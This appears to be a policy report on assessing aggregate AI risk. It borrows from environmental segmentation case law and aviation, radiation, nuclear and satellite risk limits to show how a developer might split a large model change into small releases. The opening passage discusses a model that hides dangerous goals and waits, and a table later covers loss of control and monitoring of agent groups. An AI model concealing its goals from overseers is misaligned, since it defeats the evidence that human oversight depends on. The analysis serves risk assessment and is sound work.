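Anthropic used this kind of evidence in its February report, arguing that people had used its earlier models widely enough, including for fairly high-stakes work, that warning signs would probably have appeared if those models had been pursuing dangerous goals. This is stronger evidence than the absence of a catastrophe, because smaller misbehaviour could have revealed a problem earlier. Anthropic thought dangerous goals were very unlikely in Claude Opus 4.6 too, because it was similar enough to Claude Opus 4.5. A model that hid its goals and waited could still show no warning signs, though Anthropic thought this very unlikely at the current level of capability.

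Anthropic also stated that the argument can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The report lists developments that would cast doubt on its conclusions, such as a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the last one. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) observed that the continuity between models may not last and doesn't extend to competitors.

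Anthropic's own risk estimates soon rose, even though more months had passed without a catastrophe. In April, it rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

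### Choosing a rule for each threat

An assessor will usually need several of these rules, because one model can contribute to accidents, help attackers and interact with other models. It makes sense to combine the models' risks within each type of threat first, and then across threats.

| Threat | How to combine the models' risks | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that grow with use | Add them, weighted by how much people use each model | Accident rates per unit of use, and how many users switch or join |
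| Misuse by attackers who pick one model | For each type of attack, take the figure for the most dangerous model they can get | Which models attackers know about, and how well safeguards hold |
| Misuse by attackers who try many models | Calculate the chance that at least one model's safeguards fail | How often the same trick works on several models |
| Misuse of several models together | Estimate the risk of the combination directly, since it can exceed the sum | Tests of likely pairs, repeated when new models appear |
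| Loss of control of separate models | Use the sum as a cautious upper figure, and reduce it only for a known overlap | Shared training methods and weaknesses, and records from similar models |
| Groups of interacting AI agents | Assess the whole group | Trials with many agents, and monitoring of how they communicate |
| Theft of weights | Include retired models, and count a break-in that takes several models once | Where companies store the weights, and who could reach them |

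## Testing whether a large change has been split into small ones

A developer whose policy requires a full assessment of any large change can avoid one by making the change in several small steps. Builders of roads and pipelines have long been tempted to do the same, dividing one large project into parts that officials review separately so that each looks minor. Environmental lawyers call this segmentation, and since the early 1970s judges have had to distinguish it from building a project in stages for good reasons.

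### How splitting avoids an environmental review

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), US federal agencies must prepare an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or approve a project with significant environmental effects. The statement for an 88-mile railway in Utah ran to more than 3,600 pages, according to the Supreme Court opinion excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. Because these statements can be so long, agencies often start with a much shorter environmental assessment. If they find no significant impact, they don't have to prepare the full statement.

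Suppose a road would destroy 600 acres of forest, and officials treat any loss above 200 acres as significant. If the builder applies separately for six sections of 100 acres each, no section needs a full environmental impact statement, even though the road still destroys all 600 acres.

Splitting can also settle later decisions in advance. Once five sections of the road exist, few officials will refuse the sixth and leave the road unfinished. In a New York opinion published by FindLaw, the judges wrote that separate reviews are disfavoured under state law partly because the decision on an early stage may be "practically determinative" of a later one.

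### The American tests

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations that required agencies to study "connected actions" together in environmental reviews. Two actions were connected if one triggered the other, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both were interdependent parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., quoted these regulations in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014).

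The regulations also covered cumulative impacts, defined as the effects of an action combined with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carries them out. Individually minor actions could add up to a significant impact over the years, even if the projects were unrelated. An agency could therefore be right to treat a pipeline as a separate project and still have to consider the damage from someone else's pipeline nearby.

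The Supreme Court had already limited how far ahead agencies must look, in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Environmental groups wanted one impact statement for coal mining across the Northern Great Plains, which the law-review note *Regional Impact Statement Is Not Required in the Absence of Formal Proposal* describes as parts of four states with easily strip-mined coal. The Interior Department had studied mining there but had not proposed a regional plan. The justices sided with the department and left the choice of region to its informed discretion, according to *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, a case summary by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials. But they also said an agency had to consider several proposals together if they were pending before it at the same time and would have combined effects on a region.

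The Ninth Circuit's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) concerned a gravel road in an Idaho forest. The US Forest Service assessed the road alone and found no significant environmental impact. It then assessed two sales of the timber that the road would reach, made the same finding for each separately, and approved both. A lower court thought that studying everything together would require "needless speculation", but the appeals judges disagreed and ordered a combined environmental impact statement.

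The judges reasoned that the timber sales could not go ahead without the road, and that "the road would not be built but for the contemplated timber sales". AASHTO's *Thomas v. Peterson* notes that they also cited a Forest Service letter acknowledging that upcoming sales depended on finishing parts of the road early.

A builder can have a larger plan and still be allowed to proceed in stages. In the D.C. Circuit's *Taxpayers Watchdog, Inc. v. Stanley* (1987), the judges considered whether a segment:

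- has logical end points
- is substantially useful on its own
- leaves open the choice of what to build later
- avoids irretrievably committing federal money to related projects

Los Angeles had planned an 18.6-mile subway, but after federal funding cuts it could build only the first four miles. Opponents argued that these were still the first leg of a larger system. The judges agreed, but allowed the four miles to be reviewed separately because the short line would be useful even if the city never extended it. It would connect the main railway station, a busway and two light-rail lines, and would cut travel time across the business district by a quarter.

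The first four miles of the subway also left later choices open. A methane explosion on the planned route in 1985 led Congress to forbid federal funding for any part of the subway unless the local authority agreed not to tunnel through the danger zone. The planners then considered four other routes, all of which could use those first four miles.

Judges have been stricter about arbitrary end points. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Indian Lookout Alliance v. Volpe* summarises a 1973 ruling that a highway section could not stop at a county line. The agency had to study the full 36 miles between two major highways, not the 14 miles it had chosen.

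A motive to avoid review doesn't necessarily settle whether a large change has been split into small ones. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Macht v. Skinner* describes a 1989 case in which Maryland was clearly trying to avoid NEPA by building parts of a light-rail line without federal money. The judge still refused to halt construction, partly because the project was useful on its own and had sensible end points.

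### Four upgrades to one pipeline

Of these cases, *Delaware Riverkeeper* is the closest to a series of model releases. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company laid a wider pipe alongside an old one running to New Jersey. It did so in four projects of about 130, 7, 40 and 8 miles, and applied for approval of each separately. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves such pipelines, assessed the 40-mile project without considering the others and found no significant environmental impact. According to the environmental groups that sued, that project cleared 265 acres of forest, and the four together permanently deforested 628 acres.

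FERC argued that each project was useful on its own because customers had signed contracts for the extra gas it would carry. The judges replied that, by this reasoning, the company could have sought approval for the pipeline in hundred-yard pieces, as long as it had a contract for each. All the gas flowed through all four sections, and no customer could take gas from the 40-mile project alone.

The projects also depended on each other financially. The 130-mile project added 350,000 dekatherms a day to the pipeline's capacity. The 40-mile project added 636,000, almost six times as much per mile, which shows that the size of a step can be a poor guide to its effect. The second increase was cheap because of the earlier, more expensive work, and the company used this to justify charging for the two projects together.

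The company said it had not known at the start that it would upgrade the whole line. The judges accepted that this might be true, but they cared about what FERC knew when it reviewed the 40-mile project. By then the company was building the first project, and its applications for the other two overlapped with the review. If the first project had gone into service a decade earlier, the judges would have seen the timing as evidence that the projects were separate.

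The judges sent the case back to FERC for a combined analysis. Judge Brown pointed out that several of the projects were already complete, so in practice the decision could only produce a more thorough report. Brown would have relied only on FERC's failure to study the cumulative impact, which Judge Silberman also considered the stronger ground.

### What remains of the American rules

In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed this area of law in the Utah railway case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The D.C. Circuit had ruled that the regulator paid too little attention to the extra oil drilling and refining the railway would make possible. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. They held that an agency need not study projects separate in time or place from the one it is considering,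 and that judges should give substantial deference to the agency's choice of scope.

The justices accepted an exception for projects so interrelated, and so close in time and place, that they may really be a single project within the agency's authority. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025), a critical review on an environmental law blog, describes the exception as almost unavoidable, since without it agencies could split projects freely. The review also finds the exception confusing. The justices' example was a ski resort whose review had covered follow-on housing, but that housing would have stood on private land that the federal agency didn't regulate.

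Lower courts have mostly sided with agencies since then. In September 2025 the D.C. Circuit let FERC review a gas pipeline separately from the power plant it would supply, holding that the connected-action requirement did not apply after *Seven County*, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. The National Law Review noted that the pipeline's environmental case was easier than most because gas would replace coal and reduce emissions. A different organisation, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also owned the plant, so the ruling may not settle what would happen if one company again split one pipeline into four. Agencies won about 92% of the 13 later decisions counted by NAEP, an association of environmental professionals.

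The 1978 definitions are also gone. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) completed the withdrawal of its regulations on 8 January. The Council had concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies after President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the regulations rested. In February 2026 the Interior Department rescinded more than 80% of its own NEPA regulations, including the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). According to the article *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon*, agencies can now choose whether to study cumulative effects.

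The factors from *Taxpayers Watchdog* may have a stronger legal basis than the definitions, because the judges took them from earlier court decisions rather than the Council's regulations. But a judge who applies them today will rarely overrule an agency that reasonably explains its choice. For someone assessing AI releases, the older cases are now more useful as worked examples than as a guide to current American law.

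### European courts look at the combined effect

European judges have gone further in requiring governments to consider small projects together. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, decided in 1999), the European Court of Justice examined Irish rules that generally required an assessment for a new forest only if it covered more than 70 hectares. Neighbouring areas that one applicant planted within three years counted as one. But several developers could each plant just under 70 hectares side by side, with government grants, without any of them needing an assessment.

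The Court ruled that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by ignoring the cumulative effect of projects. Thresholds could not exempt all projects of a certain type from assessment if, taken together, they were likely to have significant effects. Ireland had not assessed any peat extraction project, for example, although mechanised digging on many small sites was destroying its bogs.

The Court applied the same principle to splitting in *Ecologistas en Acción* (C-142/07, decided in 2008), about Madrid's M-30 ring road. The city had handled work on the road as separate projects. The Court held that nobody could use splitting to get round the law's purpose, and left a Spanish judge to decide whether to treat the projects as one, based on their proximity, similarities and interactions.

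A section of road that works well alone could therefore still need to be assessed together with the adjoining sections. Under the American factors, its independent usefulness would have been a strong argument for reviewing it separately.

### When a number decides

US air pollution law is a closer parallel to AI policies because its requirements depend on a numerical threshold. Under the Clean Air Act, the owner of a large factory needs a special permit before making a change that would increase emissions significantly, which for nitrogen oxides means by at least 40 tons a year. To get the permit, the owner generally has to install strict pollution controls, which can cost far more than writing an impact statement.

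Suppose a factory makes four changes in a year, and each adds 15 tons. None reaches 40 tons alone, but together they add 60. Under the rules, officials also add up a factory's other recent increases and subtract its decreases, normally over about five years, but usually only if the project under review is significant by itself. The owner of this factory therefore avoids that calculation unless officials count the four changes as one project.

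The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has given different answers about when to treat several small changes as one large change. Its 1993 guidance about a 3M research site in Maplewood, Minnesota, listed evidence that inspectors could use: several applications for minor changes in a short period, how the company funded the work, its forecasts of demand and production, what its representatives had said about their plans, and whether the projects made economic sense separately.

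In 2009 the EPA adopted a narrower test. Projects count as one if they are "substantially related", technically or economically. Being close in time is not enough. The agency also presumes that projects three or more years apart are separate, although an inspector can rebut this. The EPA soon suspended the policy to reconsider it, then decided to keep it and lifted the suspension in 2018.

A further rule applies to an owner who avoids the permit by accepting a binding limit, for example on operating hours. If the owner later relaxes the limit and that alone makes the change significant, the permit requirements apply as though construction had not yet begun.

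### Applying the tests to five releases

The judges and officials who made these rules were not thinking about AI, and applying the rules to AI models is this report's own extrapolation, with no legal force. In a hypothetical case, a developer's policy requires a full assessment of any model that scores at least ten points higher than its predecessor on a test of hacking skill. The developer releases five models in ten months.

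| Release | Main change | Rise in score | Worth releasing without the later ones? | In the developer's December plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Writes better code | 3 | Yes | No |
| March | Keeps track of one job for several days | 6 | Barely | Yes |
| May | Browses the web and runs programs | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| July | Same abilities at half the price | 0 | Yes | No |
| October | Directs hundreds of copies of itself | 7 | Yes | Yes |

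No release adds ten points or more, but the total rise is 24. In December, before the first release, the product team wrote a plan to start selling an "automated security team" in October. The plan lists the March, May and October releases as its stages. In February the developer signed contracts promising customers large refunds if the October product was late.

**Independent usefulness.** Nearly any software update passes this test if it requires only a willing customer, which was the weakness of FERC's argument about contracts. A better test, adapted from *Thomas v. Peterson*, is whether the developer would have made the release knowing that the later ones would never come out. The January and July releases pass, but the March release fails because customers had little use for a model that could follow a job for days until it could also run programs.

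**Common plan.** The December plan is good evidence that three of the releases belong together, but a shared plan isn't enough on its own, since the Los Angeles subway was also part of a plan. Most developers have a list of features they hope to build, and two features on the same list aren't necessarily one change. The December plan is stronger evidence because one release had little value without the others and the company was selling the finished combination.

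The March and October releases are seven months apart, which supports counting them together. The EPA's three-year presumption would suit AI poorly, because a developer may replace its best model several times in three years. A better test would be whether anyone has fully assessed the releases in combination since the series began.

The February contracts put the developer under pressure to release the October model whatever the test results. The developer could still withhold the model and pay the refunds, but an assessor should review the October release before the contracts are signed, when stopping would cost little. Publishing a model's weights commits the developer more strongly, because outsiders could then add the web access and the other tools themselves.

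Under these tests, the March, May and October releases count as one change of 21 points. If the assessor knows about the plan in March, a good assessment would include testing the model with any early versions of the May and October tools that the developer already has. If the assessor learns of the plan only in May, a full assessment is due because the March and May releases already total 14 points.

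A developer that counted from its last full assessment, as under Anthropic's former policy, would also have to do a new assessment in May, when the total since January reaches 17. Its count would then restart and be only 7 in October, below the threshold. If the May assessment did not cover hundreds of copies working together, the segmentation test would still require another in October, because that release completes the change that began in March.

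The running count catches a series of unrelated small improvements, which the segmentation test would not flag. A developer needs both rules, and the count should come first because it is harder to dispute.

Neither rule covers the July release, whose lower price might double the number of users. Covering it requires a trigger based on changes in use, like the one in the European code.

The EPA's rule on relaxed limits also works well for AI models. Suppose the developer had avoided a full assessment of the May release by offering it only to 50 security companies, then opened it to everyone in June. It should then have to do the assessment that a public release in May would have required. Otherwise, developers could easily avoid the assessment permanently by restricting a release temporarily.

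### Signs of splitting, and innocent explanations

An assessor who suspects splitting can look for much the same evidence as the EPA's inspectors:

- Budgets, staff messages or sales contracts treat several releases as one product.
- A release has little use until a later one arrives.
- The developer finished a feature in time for one release but held it for the next, with no technical or safety reason.
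- Test scores repeatedly rise by just less than the amount that would require a full assessment.
- Releases became smaller and more frequent soon after the company adopted the threshold.
- Every safety report relies on the one before, and the last full assessment is many versions old.
- The developer loosens safeguards shortly after an assessment that depended on them.

Several score rises of similar size can suggest that a large change has been split. If rises were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10 points, the chance that five would all fall between 8 and 10 would be 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. But progress isn't random in this way. A developer that improves its model steadily and publishes it on a fixed schedule will also produce rises of similar size. Similar rises are more suspicious when the release dates are irregular.

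Frequent releases can have many innocent explanations. A developer may need to fix a security flaw quickly, or may not yet have enough computing power to serve the full product. Customers often prefer small changes that don't break their own software. A gradual release can also be a safety measure.

The assessor doesn't usually have to decide which explanation is true. In both *Macht v. Skinner* and the European cases, the judges focused more on what the projects were or did than on why someone had divided them. If finding a connection only means that testers examine the releases together, an honest developer loses some time but isn't accused of anything. Motive matters more if a regulator wants to fine the company for evading a rule.

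New York's environmental review rules offer a sensible compromise, because they allowed an agency to review related actions separately if it clearly explained why, discussed those actions as fully as possible, and showed that separate reviews would protect the environment just as well. A developer could likewise release a product in stages if it assessed the planned combination at the start, or showed that later tests would happen early enough to change the outcome.

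### Where the comparison breaks down

NEPA is mainly procedural. An agency that has properly studied a project's damage can still approve it, so wrongly combining two projects mostly causes delay and paperwork. If a risk limit applies, combining two releases could mean that neither can go ahead. Developers would have more reason to contest the decision, and an assessor would need better grounds for it. The air permit rules are closer to a risk limit because they require owners to reduce pollution, not just report it.

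Roads and pipelines also have fixed locations, so FERC could see on a map that the four projects would form one continuous line, and the Supreme Court could ask whether oil drilling was separate in place from a railway. Model releases have no such locations, and it isn't obvious what should count as closeness between them. Two releases might share weights, tools or customers, or help the same attackers with different stages of an attack.

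Later stages are also harder to foresee in AI. A pipeline company knows roughly what eight more miles of pipe will do, but a developer often can't tell what a model will be able to do until after training it. American judges used to require agencies to make reasonable forecasts, but not to foresee the unforeseeable. For AI, that standard probably covers planned tools and features much better than abilities that might emerge from the next training run. Tests that look back over past releases are therefore more dependable than tests that need a forecast.

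Physical projects also tend to remain in place, so their effects accumulate. A new model, however, may replace an old one, and a developer can withdraw a hosted model if an assessment goes badly. This weakens the worry that early steps will determine later ones, except for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once released.

### Several developers without a common plan

Now suppose that five competing companies each make one of the five releases. They share no plan, money or contracts, and each release is useful without the others. The tests for splitting would rightly treat these as five separate projects, because nobody has divided a larger one. But an attacker who can combine the five products might be about as dangerous as one who buys them all from a single company.

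The old American rules handled splitting through cumulative impact, which also covered other people's projects. The D.C. Circuit had required a meaningful analysis to identify the area affected, the project's effects on it, other actions affecting it and their effects, and the overall result. For a model, the "area" might be one type of harm, such as attacks on hospitals' computers. A developer could estimate what its own model adds, but would need its competitors' data to estimate much of the rest.

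A stricter rule against splitting wouldn't fill that gap. Irish officials already added together the land that one forester planted in neighbouring fields, which would have caught anyone who divided a large forest into small applications. But the rule didn't cover neighbours who each planted 69 hectares. They had done nothing to evade the threshold, and the Court faulted the government that had set it.

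## Deriving a limit for one model from a limit on the total

A regulator who wants to limit a combined risk has to tell each applicant what it may do, because an applicant, whether a forester with 69 hectares or a developer with one model, can change only its own project. Aviation, radiation protection and nuclear power each connect a limit on one item with a limit on the total in a different way. Satellite regulators have mostly limited the risk from each object without limiting the total, and large fleets of satellites have made that a problem.

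### Aviation: a target divided by a hundred

The limit of one per billion flight-hours for a catastrophic system failure comes from Britain's certification of Concorde, which began in the 1960s, according to a historical appendix in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). British officials worked it out in three steps:

- They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours.
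- They estimated that about 10% of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so they wanted the rate from that cause to be below one per 10 million flight-hours.
- They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion flight-hours.

The last step was a practical shortcut, because checking the target of one per 10 million directly would have required engineers to analyse all the aircraft's systems together. *AMJ 25.1309*, the European counterpart to the FAA's guidance, calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. But using that figure lets brake engineers work to a limit without waiting for a risk estimate for the autopilot.

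The limit applies to each type of failure, and designers have to add up the probabilities of all the ways it could happen. In one of the FAA's worked examples, seven combinations of faults lead to the same failure. Their combined probability is about 2.2 in a billion per flight of two and a half hours, or 0.9 in a billion per flight-hour. This is just within the limit, although the design breaks separate rules on faults that can stay hidden for many flights. A designer who counted the combinations as seven different failures could claim seven times the allowance, just as a developer could claim extra allowance by counting each version of a model separately.

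The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. Designers must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe by itself, however unlikely that fault is. The FAA rejects a calculated figure of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It doesn't treat the figures as goals for the accident rate.

The total that British officials divided was the risk to one aircraft in one hour of flight, so it doesn't limit the number of accidents across all airlines. If the world's airliners flew 50 million hours a year, a rate of one per 10 million hours would allow five severe accidents a year from system failures, and if they flew twice as much, it would allow ten.

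### Radiation: a lower ceiling for each source

The International Commission on Radiological Protection is an independent body whose advice underlies most national rules on radiation. Its 2007 recommendations limit the dose that a member of the public receives from all regulated sources to 1 millisievert a year, not counting medical treatment. They also set a lower "constraint" on the dose from any one source. The constraint for waste disposal, for example, is at most about 0.3 millisieverts a year.

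The ICRP emphasises single sources because someone can take action on a source, which is also the main argument for per-model limits on AI. Totals are hard to check as well, since it is rarely possible to assess every dose a member of the public receives, although an employer can often add up a worker's doses.

Three sources at 0.3 millisieverts add up to 0.9, which is within the public limit, but four add up to 1.2, which exceeds it. The ICRP acknowledges the objection that constraints might not protect people exposed to several sources, but replies that one source will generally dominate a person's exposure. This is reasonable for radiation, since few people live near four waste sites, but less convincing for AI, because developers offer their models to many of the same people, wherever they live.

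The constraint is a planning tool, and the ICRP does not want regulators to treat it as a legal limit. An operator that expects to exceed it has to reconsider its protective measures and whether the constraint is suitable. An operator below the constraint still has to reduce doses as far as is reasonable.

For radioactive substances that build up in the environment, the ICRP also advises planners to check whether years of discharges could together exceed the constraint. If planners can't tell, it suggests limiting the long-lasting part of the dose to about 0.1 millisieverts a year. An AI regulator could similarly set a lower limit for open-weight models, which also accumulate.

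### Nuclear power: the change and the plant's total

Nuclear plants often change their equipment, tests and procedures, and some changes slightly increase the risk of an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how it judges such changes in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The main measure is the expected frequency of severe damage to the reactor core, which the table gives per million reactor-years.

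| Increase from the change | What the plant has to show about its total |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | No calculation required, but if the total may be well above 100, the plant should look for ways to reduce it |
| 1 to 10 | The total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | The NRC would not normally consider the change |

There are similar guidelines for accidents that quickly release a lot of radioactive material, with figures ten times lower.

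Suppose a plant starts with a total of 60 and makes seven changes that each add 5, which brings it to 95. A new study of flooding then adds 15, for a total of 110. An eighth proposed change would also add 5. That increase alone is acceptable, but the plant can't make the change because its total is already above 100. If its managers had used the original figure of 60, they would have approved the change by mistake.

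The NRC therefore wants a plant's risk model to include earlier changes. The plant should list any changes it has submitted for approval that the model doesn't yet include, and report how each affects the risk. This also helps track the combined effect of very small changes, for which the plant doesn't have to calculate the total. A plant at 50 could make 55 changes of 0.9 each and still be just below 100. Each would look negligible, but the record would show that the total had almost doubled.

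A plant can also combine changes that reduce risk with changes that increase it in one application. But it can't use a reduction in risk from unlikely events, such as earthquakes, to offset an increase in risk from fairly likely ones. An AI developer might want similar credit for retiring an old model when it releases a new one. Under a rule like the NRC's, it couldn't use a lower chance of a rare kind of sabotage to justify more frequent cyberattacks.

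The NRC keeps the boundaries between the table's rows blurry because risk models are too imprecise to sort every change with confidence. It examines a change more closely as the figures approach a boundary. The total also covers only one plant. If 100 reactors each had a core damage rate of 100 per million reactor-years, the chance of at least one suffering core damage in a given year would be about 1%.

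### Satellites: a limit for each object

When an old satellite or rocket stage falls out of orbit, pieces can survive and hit someone. Since 2001 the US government's guidelines have limited the risk of a casualty from each object to 1 in 10,000. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American commercial satellites, applies the same limit to each spacecraft. If ten satellites come down each year, all exactly at the limit, the expected number of casualties is 0.001 a year. If 6,000 come down each year, it is 0.6, even though every satellite complies.

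*Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), an FAA report to Congress, gives a total of that size. The FAA's contractor, The Aerospace Corporation, estimated 0.072 expected casualties on the ground from falling space objects in 2021 and projected 0.61 for 2035, or roughly one person killed or injured every two years. The projection assumes that operators complete twelve large constellations proposed by March 2021 and that some debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites reaches the ground. Launches of Starlink satellites account for more than 85% of the projected risk.

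In a letter of 9 October 2023, SpaceX called the FAA's claims about Starlink "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate", according to a CNN story published by ABC17 News. It complained that The Aerospace Corporation had not contacted the company or used its analysis. It also said its satellites burn up completely, unlike the older Iridium satellites mentioned in the report, according to the Space.com article *SpaceX counters FAA claims that its reentering Starlink satellites could hurt or kill people*.

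At the time, 358 Starlink satellites had come down without any reports of debris reaching the ground, according to AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public at Risk from Starlink Debris*. The absence of injuries is weak evidence, because even if each satellite had carried a 1 in 10,000 casualty risk, the expected number of casualties would have been only 0.036. The lack of debris reports is better evidence, but most uncontrolled re-entries happen over water, where nobody would find debris.

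The FAA had already acknowledged that the risk would hardly rise if SpaceX was right, and suggested that someone resolve the question. The Aerospace Corporation's separate assessment, *Large Constellation Disposal Hazards*, estimated the risk on the ground at up to one casualty every ten years and noted that there was little hard data on which debris survives reentry. A small error in the estimate for one satellite becomes a large error in the total if operators launch thousands of copies.

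There is also a case for limiting only the risk from each object. The FAA estimated any one person's risk in 2021 at about 1 in 13 billion, and argued that individual risk is a better measure than the total for such rare events. If that risk grew in proportion to the projected casualties, it would still be only about 1 in 1.6 billion in 2035. Individual risk is a suitable measure for debris that would usually hit one person, but a poor one for AI catastrophes, where the main concern is that one event could kill many people.

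By September 2023, the US government's standard practices advised operators of large constellations to limit their cumulative risk. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommended keeping the limit of 1 in 10,000 for each spacecraft and evaluating the whole system's risk every year. The FCC had asked for comments on regulating cumulative risk but had not adopted a rule. Operators that had large constellations, or might build them, preferred to keep the limit per spacecraft, while other commenters preferred a cumulative limit.

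The FAA noted that a yearly limit would be hard to administer. For example, regulators would have to decide whether to count a satellite's risk in the year it launches or the year it is expected to fall, which may be very uncertain. The FAA could change its own review of satellites before launch only by making new rules, and these wouldn't cover a foreign company launching from another country. It was also working on rules for rocket stages, because a stage that carries 60 early Starlink satellites into orbit weighs more than all 60 together.

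### Applying the designs to a limit of 1 in 1,000

Suppose again that developers release 25 models in a year, each with a lifetime risk of 0.01%, and a regulator wants to keep the total within 0.1%. As in aviation, the regulator could divide the limit in advance, giving each model an equal share of 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. Every model would exceed its share until its developer reduced the risk by 60%.

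If every model stays within its share, the total can't exceed 0.1% unless the models are more dangerous together. But the regulator has to predict how many models developers will release. If they release 40, each with a risk of 0.004%, the total could reach about 0.16%.

There are several ways of dividing the limit, and each has its own weakness.

| Method | Limit for one model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
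| Equal shares for the 25 models expected | 0.004% | Too lenient if more models arrive |
| Equal shares for an assumed 100 models | 0.001% | Needlessly strict if only 25 arrive |
| A fifth held in reserve, the rest shared by 25 models | 0.0032% | Someone has to decide who may use the reserve |
| Larger shares for the five most capable models | 0.016% for each of the five, 0.001% for each of the other 20 | Developers will argue over which models qualify |
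| Shares in proportion to use | 0.05% for a model with half of all use | Little-used models can still be dangerous if someone steals them |
| Half of the remaining allowance for each new model | 0.05%, then 0.025%, then 0.0125%, and so on | The tenth model gets only about 1 in a million |

Giving each new model half of the remaining allowance keeps the total within 0.1% for any number of models, but it would quickly become impractical. In the invented industry, the first three models would pass and the fourth would fail, although all four carry the same risk.

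A regulator could also copy aviation more closely by dividing each model's limit among threats. With four threats, a limit of 0.004% becomes 0.001% for each. Specialists in biological weapons and in cyberattacks could then work separately, but each group would have to show that the risk from its threat is no more than 1 in 100,000, and no existing test can support that claim.

A constraint like the one for radiation would limit each model to, say, 30% of the total limit, or 0.03%. All 25 models would pass easily, but if their risks add up, the total risk would be about 0.25%. If each model used its full 0.03%, the fourth would take the total over the limit. The constraint works much better if attackers choose the single most dangerous model and make one attempt. In that case 25 similar models might carry a combined risk of little more than 0.01%, and dividing the limit by 25 would be far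 too strict.

A regulator could instead check both the increase in risk from each release and the total, as the NRC does. Scaled to a limit of 0.1%, the nuclear guidelines would allow a release that adds between 0.001% and 0.01% only if the total stays within the limit. The regulator should include the new model in the total so that each release can't go slightly over the limit. Ten of the invented models would then pass and the eleventh would fail. If developers reduced the risk of each model to 0.004%, all 25 would pass.

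For an industry growing unpredictably, checking both figures seems the safest of these designs, because it doesn't depend on a forecast of the number of models. But someone has to keep the total up to date. Which models pass would also depend on the order of release, and competing companies would have good reason to object.

### What AI lacks

Aircraft engineers have far better data on failures. The FAA expects them to use component failure rates measured after early defects have shown up and before parts wear out, along with the service records of similar parts where they exist. It has kept the figures from Concorde because aircraft designed under this approach have proved acceptably safe, so the arbitrary assumption of 100 failures has been tested in practice for decades.

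AI developers can't test a limit on catastrophes in this way, because uneventful years are weak evidence about small risks. They could use records of smaller incidents, but someone would have to judge how often such an incident would turn into a catastrophe.

The other industries' figures are also poorly suited to much of the risk from AI, including malicious use, which is one of the main threats. The FAA uses its probabilities only for what it calls "statistically controllable" hazards. The ICRP sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the yearly risk that a member of the public dies from accidental exposure to one source, but it warns that nobody can be sure of having foreseen every unlikely event that might start an accident. It also says that malicious acts are less predictable and need a separate approach.

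AI models also change faster than the systems in these industries. The NRC expects a plant's risk model to match the plant as built and operated. That is much easier for a power station than for an AI service whose developer may replace the model or give it new tools within weeks. Several models may have changed by the time an assessor has estimated the AI industry's total risk.

The number of models that would share the limit is also uncertain. An aircraft has a finite set of systems, and the FAA could base its satellite projection on constellations that companies had already proposed to the FCC. Without similar notice of planned AI releases, a regulator would have to guess how many models to divide a limit among. It would also need a firm definition of a model before it could divide the limit.

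AI regulators could still borrow the rules that don't depend on probabilities. The ban on catastrophes from a single fault works even if nobody knows how likely the fault is. The NRC requires several layers of protection, partly to guard against failures that nobody thought to include in the risk model. A comparable rule for an AI model might forbid relying on a single filter, password or employee to stop an attacker from causing a catastrophe. The layers also have to be independent in practice, and the FAA expects designers to check that they are. A developer with two filters built from the same model would have to show that one trick couldn't defeat both.

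## Accounting for the whole industry

The manager of a nuclear plant can cancel one risky change to make room for another, but an AI developer can't cancel a competitor's model and may not know about it until its release. Limiting the industry's total risk therefore requires either an authority that can restrain every developer or an agreement among the developers.

### What one developer can promise

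Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that pausing while competitors continue could make the world less safe. The policy therefore lists, for each dangerous capability, what the company plans to do regardless of competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's own plans are close to the industry recommendations for known chemical and biological weapons. It will keep its existing filters, access controls and security, and expects to meet the industry standard as well. The two differ much more for models that can automate AI research. Under the industry recommendation, developers would make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states couldn't cause a catastrophe with the model or its stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, tests of its models and safeguards, and Risk Reports with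 outside review.

Anthropic also promises to try to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs about the same, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

Anthropic's promises to delay models that can automate AI research apply only when it has a clear lead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards. If a close competitor has weak safeguards, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for that situation.

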